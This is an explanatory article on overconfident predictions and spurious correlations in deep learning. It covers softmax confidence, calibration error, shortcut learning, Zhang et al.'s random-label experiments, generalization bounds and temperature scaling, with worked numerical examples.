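# Overconfident predictions and extrapolation from spurious correlations in deep learning

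## What are an overconfident prediction and a spurious correlation?

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn from examples. Many are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for that label. A network's predictions are overconfident when those probabilities are higher, on average, than the share of its labels that are correct. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training examples but does not hold reliably where people use the network. The two problems often occur together, because a network that has learned such a link can use it to choose a wrong label and give that label a very high probability.

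Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into wolves, dogs and foxes. In its training photographs, every wolf stands on snow and no dog or fox does. Given a photograph of a husky on snow, it returns "wolf" with probability 0.96. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a real classifier that researchers deliberately built with this fault, but reports no confidence figure for it. The 0.96 and the fox class are invented for this example.

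### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each label. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. Suppose that for the husky they come out at 5.0 for wolf, 1.5 for dog and 0 for fox. A function called softmax turns $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into $K$ probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials of the three logits are about 148.4, 4.5 and 1.0, which add up to 153.9. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.96 for wolf, 0.03 for dog and 0.01 for fox. The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, $\hat{p} = \max_k p_k$. This usage is standard. A common criticism, noted in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on image networks, is that softmax confidence often fails to match the true likelihood of a correct answer.

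Only the differences between logits matter in this formula. Subtracting ten from all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a photograph that scores badly on every label can still get 0.96 for the least bad one. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a bug splattered across the page. The program has no "none of the above" option, so the probabilities of the ten digits must still sum to one. Adding that option is difficult because developers rarely have examples of everything that would belong under it.

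Where do the logits come from? Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$, and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to it. With natural logarithms, an example adds 0.69 to the loss if its correct label gets a probability of 0.5, 0.04 if it gets 0.96, and 0.01 if it gets 0.99. If the husky had been in the training set with the label "dog", it would have added about 3.5. So confident mistakes on training examples increase the loss heavily, and extra confidence in answers that are already right still reduces it a little.

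That might sound like a recipe for exaggeration, but in principle it isn't one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite a standard result: in expectation, the cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum only when the model recovers the true probabilities of the labels given the input. A small case shows why. If 70% of the photographs with a certain look show dogs and the rest show wolves, a network that gives "dog" probability $q$ on all of them has an average loss of

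$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, hence $q = 0.7$. Any other number costs more.

The same reasoning applies to snow. Every animal on snow in the training photographs is a wolf, so the loss falls as the predicted probability of "wolf" on snow approaches 1. A confidence of 0.96 fits those photographs and is wrong only when the animal on snow is a husky.

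Rudner and Toner write that training optimizes for accurate outputs rather than calibrated probabilities, so there is no particular reason to believe that an answer scored 99.9% is safer than one scored 95%. The standard result weakens this concern for inputs that resemble the training data, provided there is enough of that data, but it doesn't apply to kinds of input the training data lacked.

### Calibration, and how to measure it

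No single photograph can settle whether 0.96 was too high, since each answer is simply right or wrong. The test needs a group of answers. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

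Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration in which a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. Rudner and Toner illustrate why calibration matters with a doctor who has two eye scans, one indicating a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and the other a 30% chance. Neither patient is likely to have the disease, but the doctor would probably order further tests only for the second. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, that decision may be wrong.

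The common summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ they take the average confidence and the accuracy, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

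Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and 40 at confidence 0.60.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09, and all of it comes from the most confident answers. Its accuracy on the other answers matches its confidence exactly.

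ECE is calculated from absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence is useful for catching errors. A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.72 for every photograph and gets 72 in 100 right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the 28 mistakes. And because ECE is an average, it can hide confident errors on a small group of inputs. If ten of a thousand test photographs show dogs on snow, and the classifier gets all ten wrong at confidence 0.96, those errors raise the ECE by at most 0.01.

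Whether the wolf classifier looks well calibrated depends most on the choice of test photographs. If they come from the same collection as the training photographs, they contain no dogs on snow, and the classifier may look very well calibrated. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. They stress that a model that seems well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

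### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a photograph is so blurred that nobody could tell whether it shows a wolf or a dog, more training photographs won't restore the lost detail. The right output is close to an even split between wolf and dog, and a network can learn to produce it. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives wrong labels caused by imprecise measurement as another source of aleatoric uncertainty.

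A classifier that has never been trained on jackals lacks the knowledge to identify one, even in a sharp photograph. Labelled photographs of jackals would supply that knowledge. Uncertainty that more data could remove is called epistemic. According to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), it tends to dominate when inputs are unfamiliar or training coverage is thin, and it needs its own remedies, such as abstention (declining to answer) or looking the answer up.

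Softmax represents both kinds of uncertainty with the same set of probabilities, so an even split on the jackal would look just like an even split on the blurred photograph. Worse, nothing in the formula makes the split on the jackal even. The jackal's logits can take any values, including 5.0, 1.5 and 0.

Like the jackal, the husky on snow is a case the training set didn't cover, though this is less obvious. The training set had many photographs of dogs and many of snow, but none of dogs on snow, so it was unclear whether the label should depend on the animal or the ground. Adding enough photographs of dogs on snow and wolves off snow could resolve the ambiguity.

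### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) classifies decision rules by where they work. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source, so a routine test detects it. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the examples change systematically, for instance when the photos show dogs in snow.

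Their demonstration uses a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The images can be sorted in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple three-layer network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and label. The network had no way to learn from the training images that people meant it to use shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have used this particular shortcut.

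In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link is due to coincidence or a third factor. Such a correlation can still be useful, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well without causing them. Bell and Wang closely read 65 papers and found that machine-learning researchers rarely discuss causes when they call a correlation spurious. Instead, they mean that it is irrelevant to the task, that it does not generalize to new data, that a human would not use it, or that using it does harm.

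One of these objections can apply without the other. Suppose the wolves in a park keep to a snowy plateau and the dogs to a village below the snow line. Snow is then an excellent cue for sorting photographs from the park's cameras, even if no zoologist would rely on it. If the same classifier is used at a ski resort, the cue becomes spurious, although neither the model nor its training data has changed. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what the developer or user intends. Intent does determine where the model will be used, but once that is fixed, whether snow goes with wolves there is a question of fact. For confident errors, the objection about generalization is the one that matters.

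### Language models as classifiers

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is in effect a classifier that runs over and over. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks one token and appends it to the text. The basic training uses the cross-entropy loss again, with the token that actually came next in the training text as the correct label. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $x$ is the product of the steps:

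$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the closest counterpart to a classifier's confidence. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions about images, notes that one could in theory estimate an answer's uncertainty from this product. But the owners of proprietary models may not release token probabilities, in which case researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words.

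The product has its own problem, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Rudner and Toner mention "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gave these three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, each would look doubtful, even though the right city had a total probability of 0.95.

A confident tone is different from a high predicted probability. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training rewards a plausible continuation of the text, whether or not it is true, and that when a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a fluent, confident-looking sentence. A made-up date of birth can sound as certain as a real one even if the model gave the token for the day a probability of only 0.05.

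Spurious correlations also occur in text. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) uses the correlation between surnames and nationalities as its main example. A model that has no information about a particular person can still infer a nationality from the surname, and the paper reports that stronger correlations of this kind make models more confident in their wrong answers.

Two papers are cited together for the claim that deep networks extrapolate from spurious correlations and so make overconfident predictions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that standard image networks could fit randomly assigned labels with no training error. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed research on generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and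 listed wrong correlations learned in training as one of several causes. (Later works usually date the two papers 2017 and 2023.) The first paper shows that networks can fit patterns that mean nothing outside the training set, and the second adds that learning a wrong pattern can lead to false output. Each paper supports only part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and error rather than confidence, and random labels offer no correlation to learn, so their networks had to memorize. Ji and colleagues give wrong correlations only one sentence, and the other causes they list include mismatched training data and the way a program picks its next word.

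## What did Zhang et al. (2017) show about networks that fit random labels?

Zhang et al. (2017) adapted the randomization test from statistics, in which a researcher destroys the relationship that a method is supposed to have found, runs the method again, and checks whether the result changes. They destroyed the relationship between images and their labels by assigning labels at random. If a network gets every training image right because it has learned what cats and trucks look like, it should do much worse on the training images when it is trained on randomly assigned labels.

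On the training images, it hardly did worse at all.

### The same networks on scrambled data

The experiments used two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 the researchers trained small versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, along with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. On ImageNet they trained the larger Inception V3. They prepared the data in six ways:

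- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability $p$, an image trades its label for one drawn at random.
- Random labels: every label is random.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian noise: random pixels with the same mean and variance as the real images.

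The random labels stayed the same on every pass over the data, so each network could memorize them. The researchers also did not change the hyperparameters, which are settings people choose before training, such as the size of each weight update. The accuracies below come from runs without explicit regularization, meaning techniques intended to discourage memorizing.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
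|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for classifying new images. The 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet is perhaps the most surprising figure, since the training set has more than a million arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would probably have raised it to 100%.

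Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. The networks also fit the shuffled and random images. The loss started falling sooner on pure noise than on real images with random labels, possibly because two noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of cats do, which makes them easier to label differently.

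When only some of the labels were corrupted, training error stayed at zero for every $p$, while test error rose steadily with $p$ towards the 90% of random guessing. So at intermediate values of $p$, the networks learned the signal that remained and memorized the rest. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies this kind of mixture mathematically. Some labels follow a rule and others are random, and the analysis measures separately how well a model generalizes the rule and how well it memorizes the random labels.

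### What regularization changed

Zhang and colleagues tested three common regularizers. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Dropout randomly sets part of a layer's output to zero during training. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or flipped ones.

With true labels, these regularizers helped but were not essential. The small Inception network, which has 1,649,402 parameters, reached 89.05% test accuracy with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where Inception V3 scored 77.84% with all three regularizers, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none.

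The regularizers mostly failed to stop networks from memorizing random labels. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the deeper perceptron still reached 100% training accuracy, and the shallower perceptron reached 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. The small Inception network fit 99.93% of the random labels with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, although both runs needed more passes and a changed setting. On ImageNet with random labels, Inception V3 reached 91.18% training accuracy with both dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. However, the weight-decay tests on CIFAR-10 used only each model's default strength, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented memorization.

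### Why the result empties the usual guarantees

Statistical learning theory tries to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. Many of its bounds depend on how flexible the whole class of available functions is. One measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that answer $+1$ or $-1$, and for inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

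$$\text{Rad}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is a coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$, used as a random label. The product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is $1$ when the function matches the label and $-1$ when it doesn't, so the average is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a function that gets half the labels right. The maximum is the average for the best function in the class on a given set of coin flips, and the expectation averages this maximum over all sets. In effect, the formula describes the random-label experiment with two possible labels.

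In a typical bound, error on new data is at most the training error, plus the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. This is informative for some classes of functions. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, work through the case of linear functions whose weight vector has length at most $\alpha$, on inputs of length at most $\beta$. The complexity is then at most $\alpha\beta/\sqrt{n}$. If $\alpha\beta$ is 10 and there are 50,000 examples, this limit is about 0.045, and four times as much data would halve it.

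If a class can fit any random labels, its Rademacher complexity is 1. The bound on its error rate is then at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Zhang et al. expect the complexity to be close to 1 for many of the networks, and they state that their observations carry over to two-class problems. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, has the same problem. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane and apparently at least tens of thousands for large networks.

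The ordinary training procedure reached functions that fit random labels, which also counts against defending the classical account by saying that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, doesn't help either. It depends only on the training algorithm, not on the labels, so it can't explain why the small Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones.

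### A two-layer network that fits anything

The paper also has a theorem: for any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions, and any target values, a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights fits them exactly. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. It computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\ 0\}$$

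The $d$ entries of $a$, the $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and the $n$ output weights $w_j$ add up to $2n + d$ parameters.

The proof starts by choosing a direction $a$ along which the points all have different positions $x_i = \langle a, z_i \rangle$, which is always possible when the points are distinct. We number the points from left to right and place one threshold just before each position, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore choose the output weights one at a time, because each new weight sets the output at its own point without changing the outputs at earlier points. In matrix form, the equations are $Aw = y$, where $A$ is lower triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so a solution exists for every $y$.

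Take three points at positions 1, 2 and 3, with arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1, and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The equations are

$$0.5w_1 = 1, \qquad 1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 0, \qquad 2.5w_1 + 1.5w_2 + 0.5w_3 = 1$$

and they give $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -6$ and $w_3 = 10$. The network reproduces all three labels. At position 1.5, between a point labelled 1 and a point labelled 0, it outputs 2, and at position 4 it outputs 7. Neither number means anything. They are by-products of forcing the function through the three points.

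For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so 103,072 weights are enough. (The researchers cropped their images to 28 by 28 pixels, which lowers the count to 102,352.) This network has one output, which would have to take a different value for each of the ten classes. Giving each class its own output requires ten sets of $w_j$ and raises the total to 553,072 weights, about a third as many as the small Inception network has.

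The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### What a perfect fit is evidence of

The small Inception network scored 100% on its training images whether the labels were real or random, so no one could tell from that score alone which labels it had trained on. A perfect fit to the training set is therefore no evidence that the network learned a real rule, at least for networks of this size. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images.

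Held-out images from the same source expose this kind of failure at once, as the 9.78% shows, though they miss shortcuts.

The paper reports no confidence figures, so it supports only a weak conclusion about overconfidence. The largest of ten probabilities is at least 0.1, so a network that is right 9.78% of the time must be at least slightly overconfident on average. The published accuracies don't show how overconfident, because they are compatible with an average confidence of 0.11, which would be a trivial fault, or 0.99, which would be a serious one. Fitting every label does raise confidence on the training images, because of the cross-entropy loss.

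The experiment shows that networks have enough capacity to store arbitrary associations, but not that they tend to learn them over a real pattern when one is available. It also doesn't test spurious correlations, because the randomly labeled data had none to learn.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real data by storing examples one by one. They trained the same kind of network 100 times for a single pass over the data, each time from a different random start. Some real examples were classified correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. If the networks had been storing each example separately, no example should have been consistently easier than another. When the images were replaced with noise, the differences between examples were about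 what chance would produce.

They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones and tracked the networks during training. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fit most of the training set, then declined as they fit the random labels. The networks apparently learned what many examples had in common first and memorized the exceptions afterwards. The learned function also became more complex during training, in that a tiny change in the pixels could change the predicted class of more images.

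Arpit and colleagues partly qualify the earlier result on regularization. They tried a range of regularization strengths and found that dropout in particular could limit accuracy on random labels without lowering the best accuracy on real ones. Regularizers therefore affect how fast networks memorize, though they may not explain why networks generalize.

Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 different images. In one setup, this second round was faster than training from scratch, even when the new labels were real. They traced part of the benefit to the first layer, whose weights had aligned with the main directions of variation in the image patches.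 With a different initialization scale and number of random classes, the second round was slower than training from scratch. In both setups, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than with training from scratch.

Later work has found more of this hidden structure. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites experiments by Ketha and Ramaswamy in which probes (simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input) generalized better than one would expect from a network trained to memorize. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by adding outputs trained to predict random labels from different layers of a network. The paper reports that memorization can hurt generalization but helps it in some scenarios.

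The order in which networks learn patterns offers no reassurance about spurious correlations. Arpit and colleagues show that networks favour simple patterns shared by many examples, and a white background in many wolf photos is such a pattern. Their result suggests that a network would learn the snow early and memorize any wolves photographed on grass later, though they didn't test such a case.

### Did generalization need rethinking?

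Benign overfitting, or benign interpolation, occurs when a network fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still does well on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it never called for new theory. His first point is that other models behave the same way. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows for the higher-order terms, draws a simple curve through simple data and can also pass through pure noise. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that long predates the deep learning boom, reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly corrupted labels. It fits every training label, and its performance on new images declines steadily as the corruption grows. Zhang and colleagues had reported something similar. A kernel method, which classifies images by their similarity to the training images, fit CIFAR-10 exactly with no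 regularization and had a test error of 17% after some preprocessing.

Wilson's second point is that some older bounds survive the random-label test. They depend on the particular function that training found, rather than on everything the network could have represented. For error rates, one such bound states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

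Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error of the function $h$, $R(h)$ is its expected error on new data, and $P(h)$ is a weight assigned to $h$ before anyone looks at the data. A natural choice of $P(h)$ gives more weight to functions that compress to a shorter file. Each bit of file length then adds about 0.69 to $\log \frac{1}{P(h)}$.

As a rough example, suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and compresses to 10,000 bits. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on its error is about 26%. If the labels are random, a network that fits them must encode them in some form, and 50,000 random choices among ten classes take about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, as it should. Real calculations can give tighter bounds. Wilson cites a bound from Lotfi et al. (2022) of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, which holds with at least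 95% probability.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, think this still leaves something unexplained. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem connects it to a small generalization gap without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer explanations, training favours simple individual functions, such as smooth or compressible ones. But how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. Bounds of the kind Wilson favours are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible, which they regard as an assumption about the learning problem.

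The earlier kernel experiments give their caution some support. Gradient descent on linear models tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, which is one popular notion of simplicity. But when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390 and the test error halved.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Wilson's bound is a valid theorem, and it certifies a network once somebody has shown that the network fits and compresses. It doesn't explain why training on real photographs should produce compressible networks. Wilson himself says it is an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compression. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible answers, including that the world is simple, that people collect data in ways that make it simple, and that images have statistical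 regularities that suit these networks, but they endorse none of them.

Both the classical bounds and Wilson's assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. For errors caused by spurious correlations, this shared assumption matters more than the outcome of the dispute. "Snow means wolf" is a very short rule, so if it fits the training photographs perfectly, the compression bound guarantees a low error rate on more photographs from the same source. The bound guarantees nothing for photographs from elsewhere, such as one of a husky at a ski resort.

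## Why does a network's output probability not measure what it knows?

When a classifier labels the husky on snow "wolf" with probability 0.96, that number comes from a softmax over the logits of one trained network. It can differ from how much the network has learned about such photographs for three reasons. First, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the network has fitted every training label. Second, training produces one function, although many others fit the same data. Third, in a common type of network, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

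### Why training keeps raising confidence

Take two classes, and suppose a network already classifies every training photograph correctly. On each one, the logit of the correct label exceeds the other logit by at least $m$, the margin. Now multiply all the logits by a number $s$ greater than 1. The labels stay the same, and so does the accuracy. For a photograph exactly at the margin, the probability of the correct label becomes $1/(1+e^{-sm})$, and the loss becomes

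$$\log\left(1 + e^{-sm}\right)$$

This falls towards zero as $s$ grows but never gets there. With $m = 1$:

| Scale $s$ | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

With $K$ classes the loss is at most $\log(1 + (K-1)e^{-sm})$, which also shrinks to zero.

A network can easily make this change because its last layer computes the logits as weighted sums, so multiplying that layer's weights and constants by $s$ multiplies the logits by $s$. Training moves in small steps and changes many other things as well, but it can always lower the loss by raising confidence. Progress slows as $s$ grows. If training adjusted only $s$, and $s$ started at 0 and moved at a speed equal to the slope of the loss, it would take about 152 units of time to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. This slowdown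 is one reason real networks reach very high confidence but not certainty.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves a general version for any number of classes. If a network misclassifies at least one example in a dataset, one scale gives the lowest average loss. If it misclassifies none, the loss keeps falling as the scale increases, so no finite scale is best. The proof concerns a separate dataset used to adjust a finished network, but the algebra is the same for the training set.

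Wrong labels turn rising confidence into overconfidence. Suppose the classes are dogs and wolves, and somebody entered 10% of the labels wrongly, at random. The right confidence is then 0.9, for the same reason that 0.7 was right when 70% of the photographs with a certain look showed dogs. A small network that can't memorize the wrong labels will arrive at 0.9 by itself. If it identifies the true animal every time with a logit gap of $s$, its average loss is

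$$0.9 \log\left(1 + e^{-s}\right) + 0.1 \log\left(1 + e^{s}\right)$$

which is lowest at $s = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the confidence is exactly 0.9. A large network can fit the wrong labels too, as the random-label experiments showed. It then makes no training errors that would hold the logits down, and its confidence approaches 1 on every training photograph, including the mislabelled ones.

Suppose this large network still identifies the true animal in new photographs, with a gap of 10, and the new labels contain the same share of mistakes. Its predictions match the labels 90% of the time, but its confidence is 0.99995. Its average loss on the new photographs is about 1.00, compared with 0.33 for the small network, which has the same accuracy.

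The cross-entropy loss doesn't prevent this, because its minimum lies at the true probabilities only on average over the whole source of the data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee applies in the limit of infinite data, and that overfitting, or a model that doesn't match the data, can break it in practice. A finite training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. That label's frequency for the photograph is therefore 100%, and a network with enough capacity can match this frequency with its output probability.

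### How overconfidence appeared in image networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, whose connections let signals skip layers. Both classified images from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.85%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%.

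They then varied the design of the networks. ECE grew substantially when they made a ResNet deeper or gave each layer more filters, although both changes can reduce classification error. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy.

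We would expect the weight-decay result if growing logits cause the overconfidence, since large logits generally need large weights. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$ to the loss in the table above makes the best scale finite. The best scale is about 3.4 with $\lambda = 0.01$, for a confidence of 0.966, and about 5.2 with $\lambda = 0.001$, for a confidence of 0.995. Guo and colleagues note that the top ImageNet models of 2015 used an order of magnitude less weight decay than models of previous years.

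Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer ResNet through training on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (the 250th pass over the data), the network's test error and its cross-entropy loss on test images both dropped immediately. The loss then started rising again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. So the network was labelling more images correctly as its probabilities got worse. They connected this result with Zhang and colleagues' finding that large networks generalize well even with little regularization. They suggested that such networks may still overfit, but that the overfitting "manifests in probabilistic error rather than classification error". The large network with 10% wrong labels is in the same situation. Guo and colleagues said that their experiments did not establish causes.

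*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer (an image model with an architecture first designed for language) and a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In all three, ECE on held-out data reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. The ResNet-50's ECE was lowest at epoch 60 of 200. At epoch 40, the model was both less accurate and worse calibrated.

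Xie and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-10 images into two groups, according to whether the ResNet-50's confidence on them was high or low early in training. Its confidence on the high-confidence images stayed high. Its confidence on the low-confidence images rose with further training until it was close to that of the first group, which largely erased the early network's distinction between clear and doubtful images.

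Better accuracy may not require this loss of calibration, although Guo and colleagues described the two as a trade-off. Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that the loss is avoidable. They saved the early network and penalized the final one for moving too far from the early network's predictions and from class probabilities derived from its internal features. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the penalties lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 9.19% to 1.28% and raised its accuracy from 76.75% to 77.66%.

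Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, since it might be expected to make confidence steadily less reliable as networks gain parameters, and this does not happen in some simple models. In theoretical work on high-dimensional logistic regression cited by Mattei and Loureiro, calibration gets both better and worse as the number of parameters grows. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, found a similar curve in a simplified two-layer network with random first-layer weights, even with the regularization set to its best value.

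### Temperature scaling

If the main fault is that all the logits are too large, dividing them by a constant should repair it. Guo and colleagues called this temperature scaling. The corrected confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

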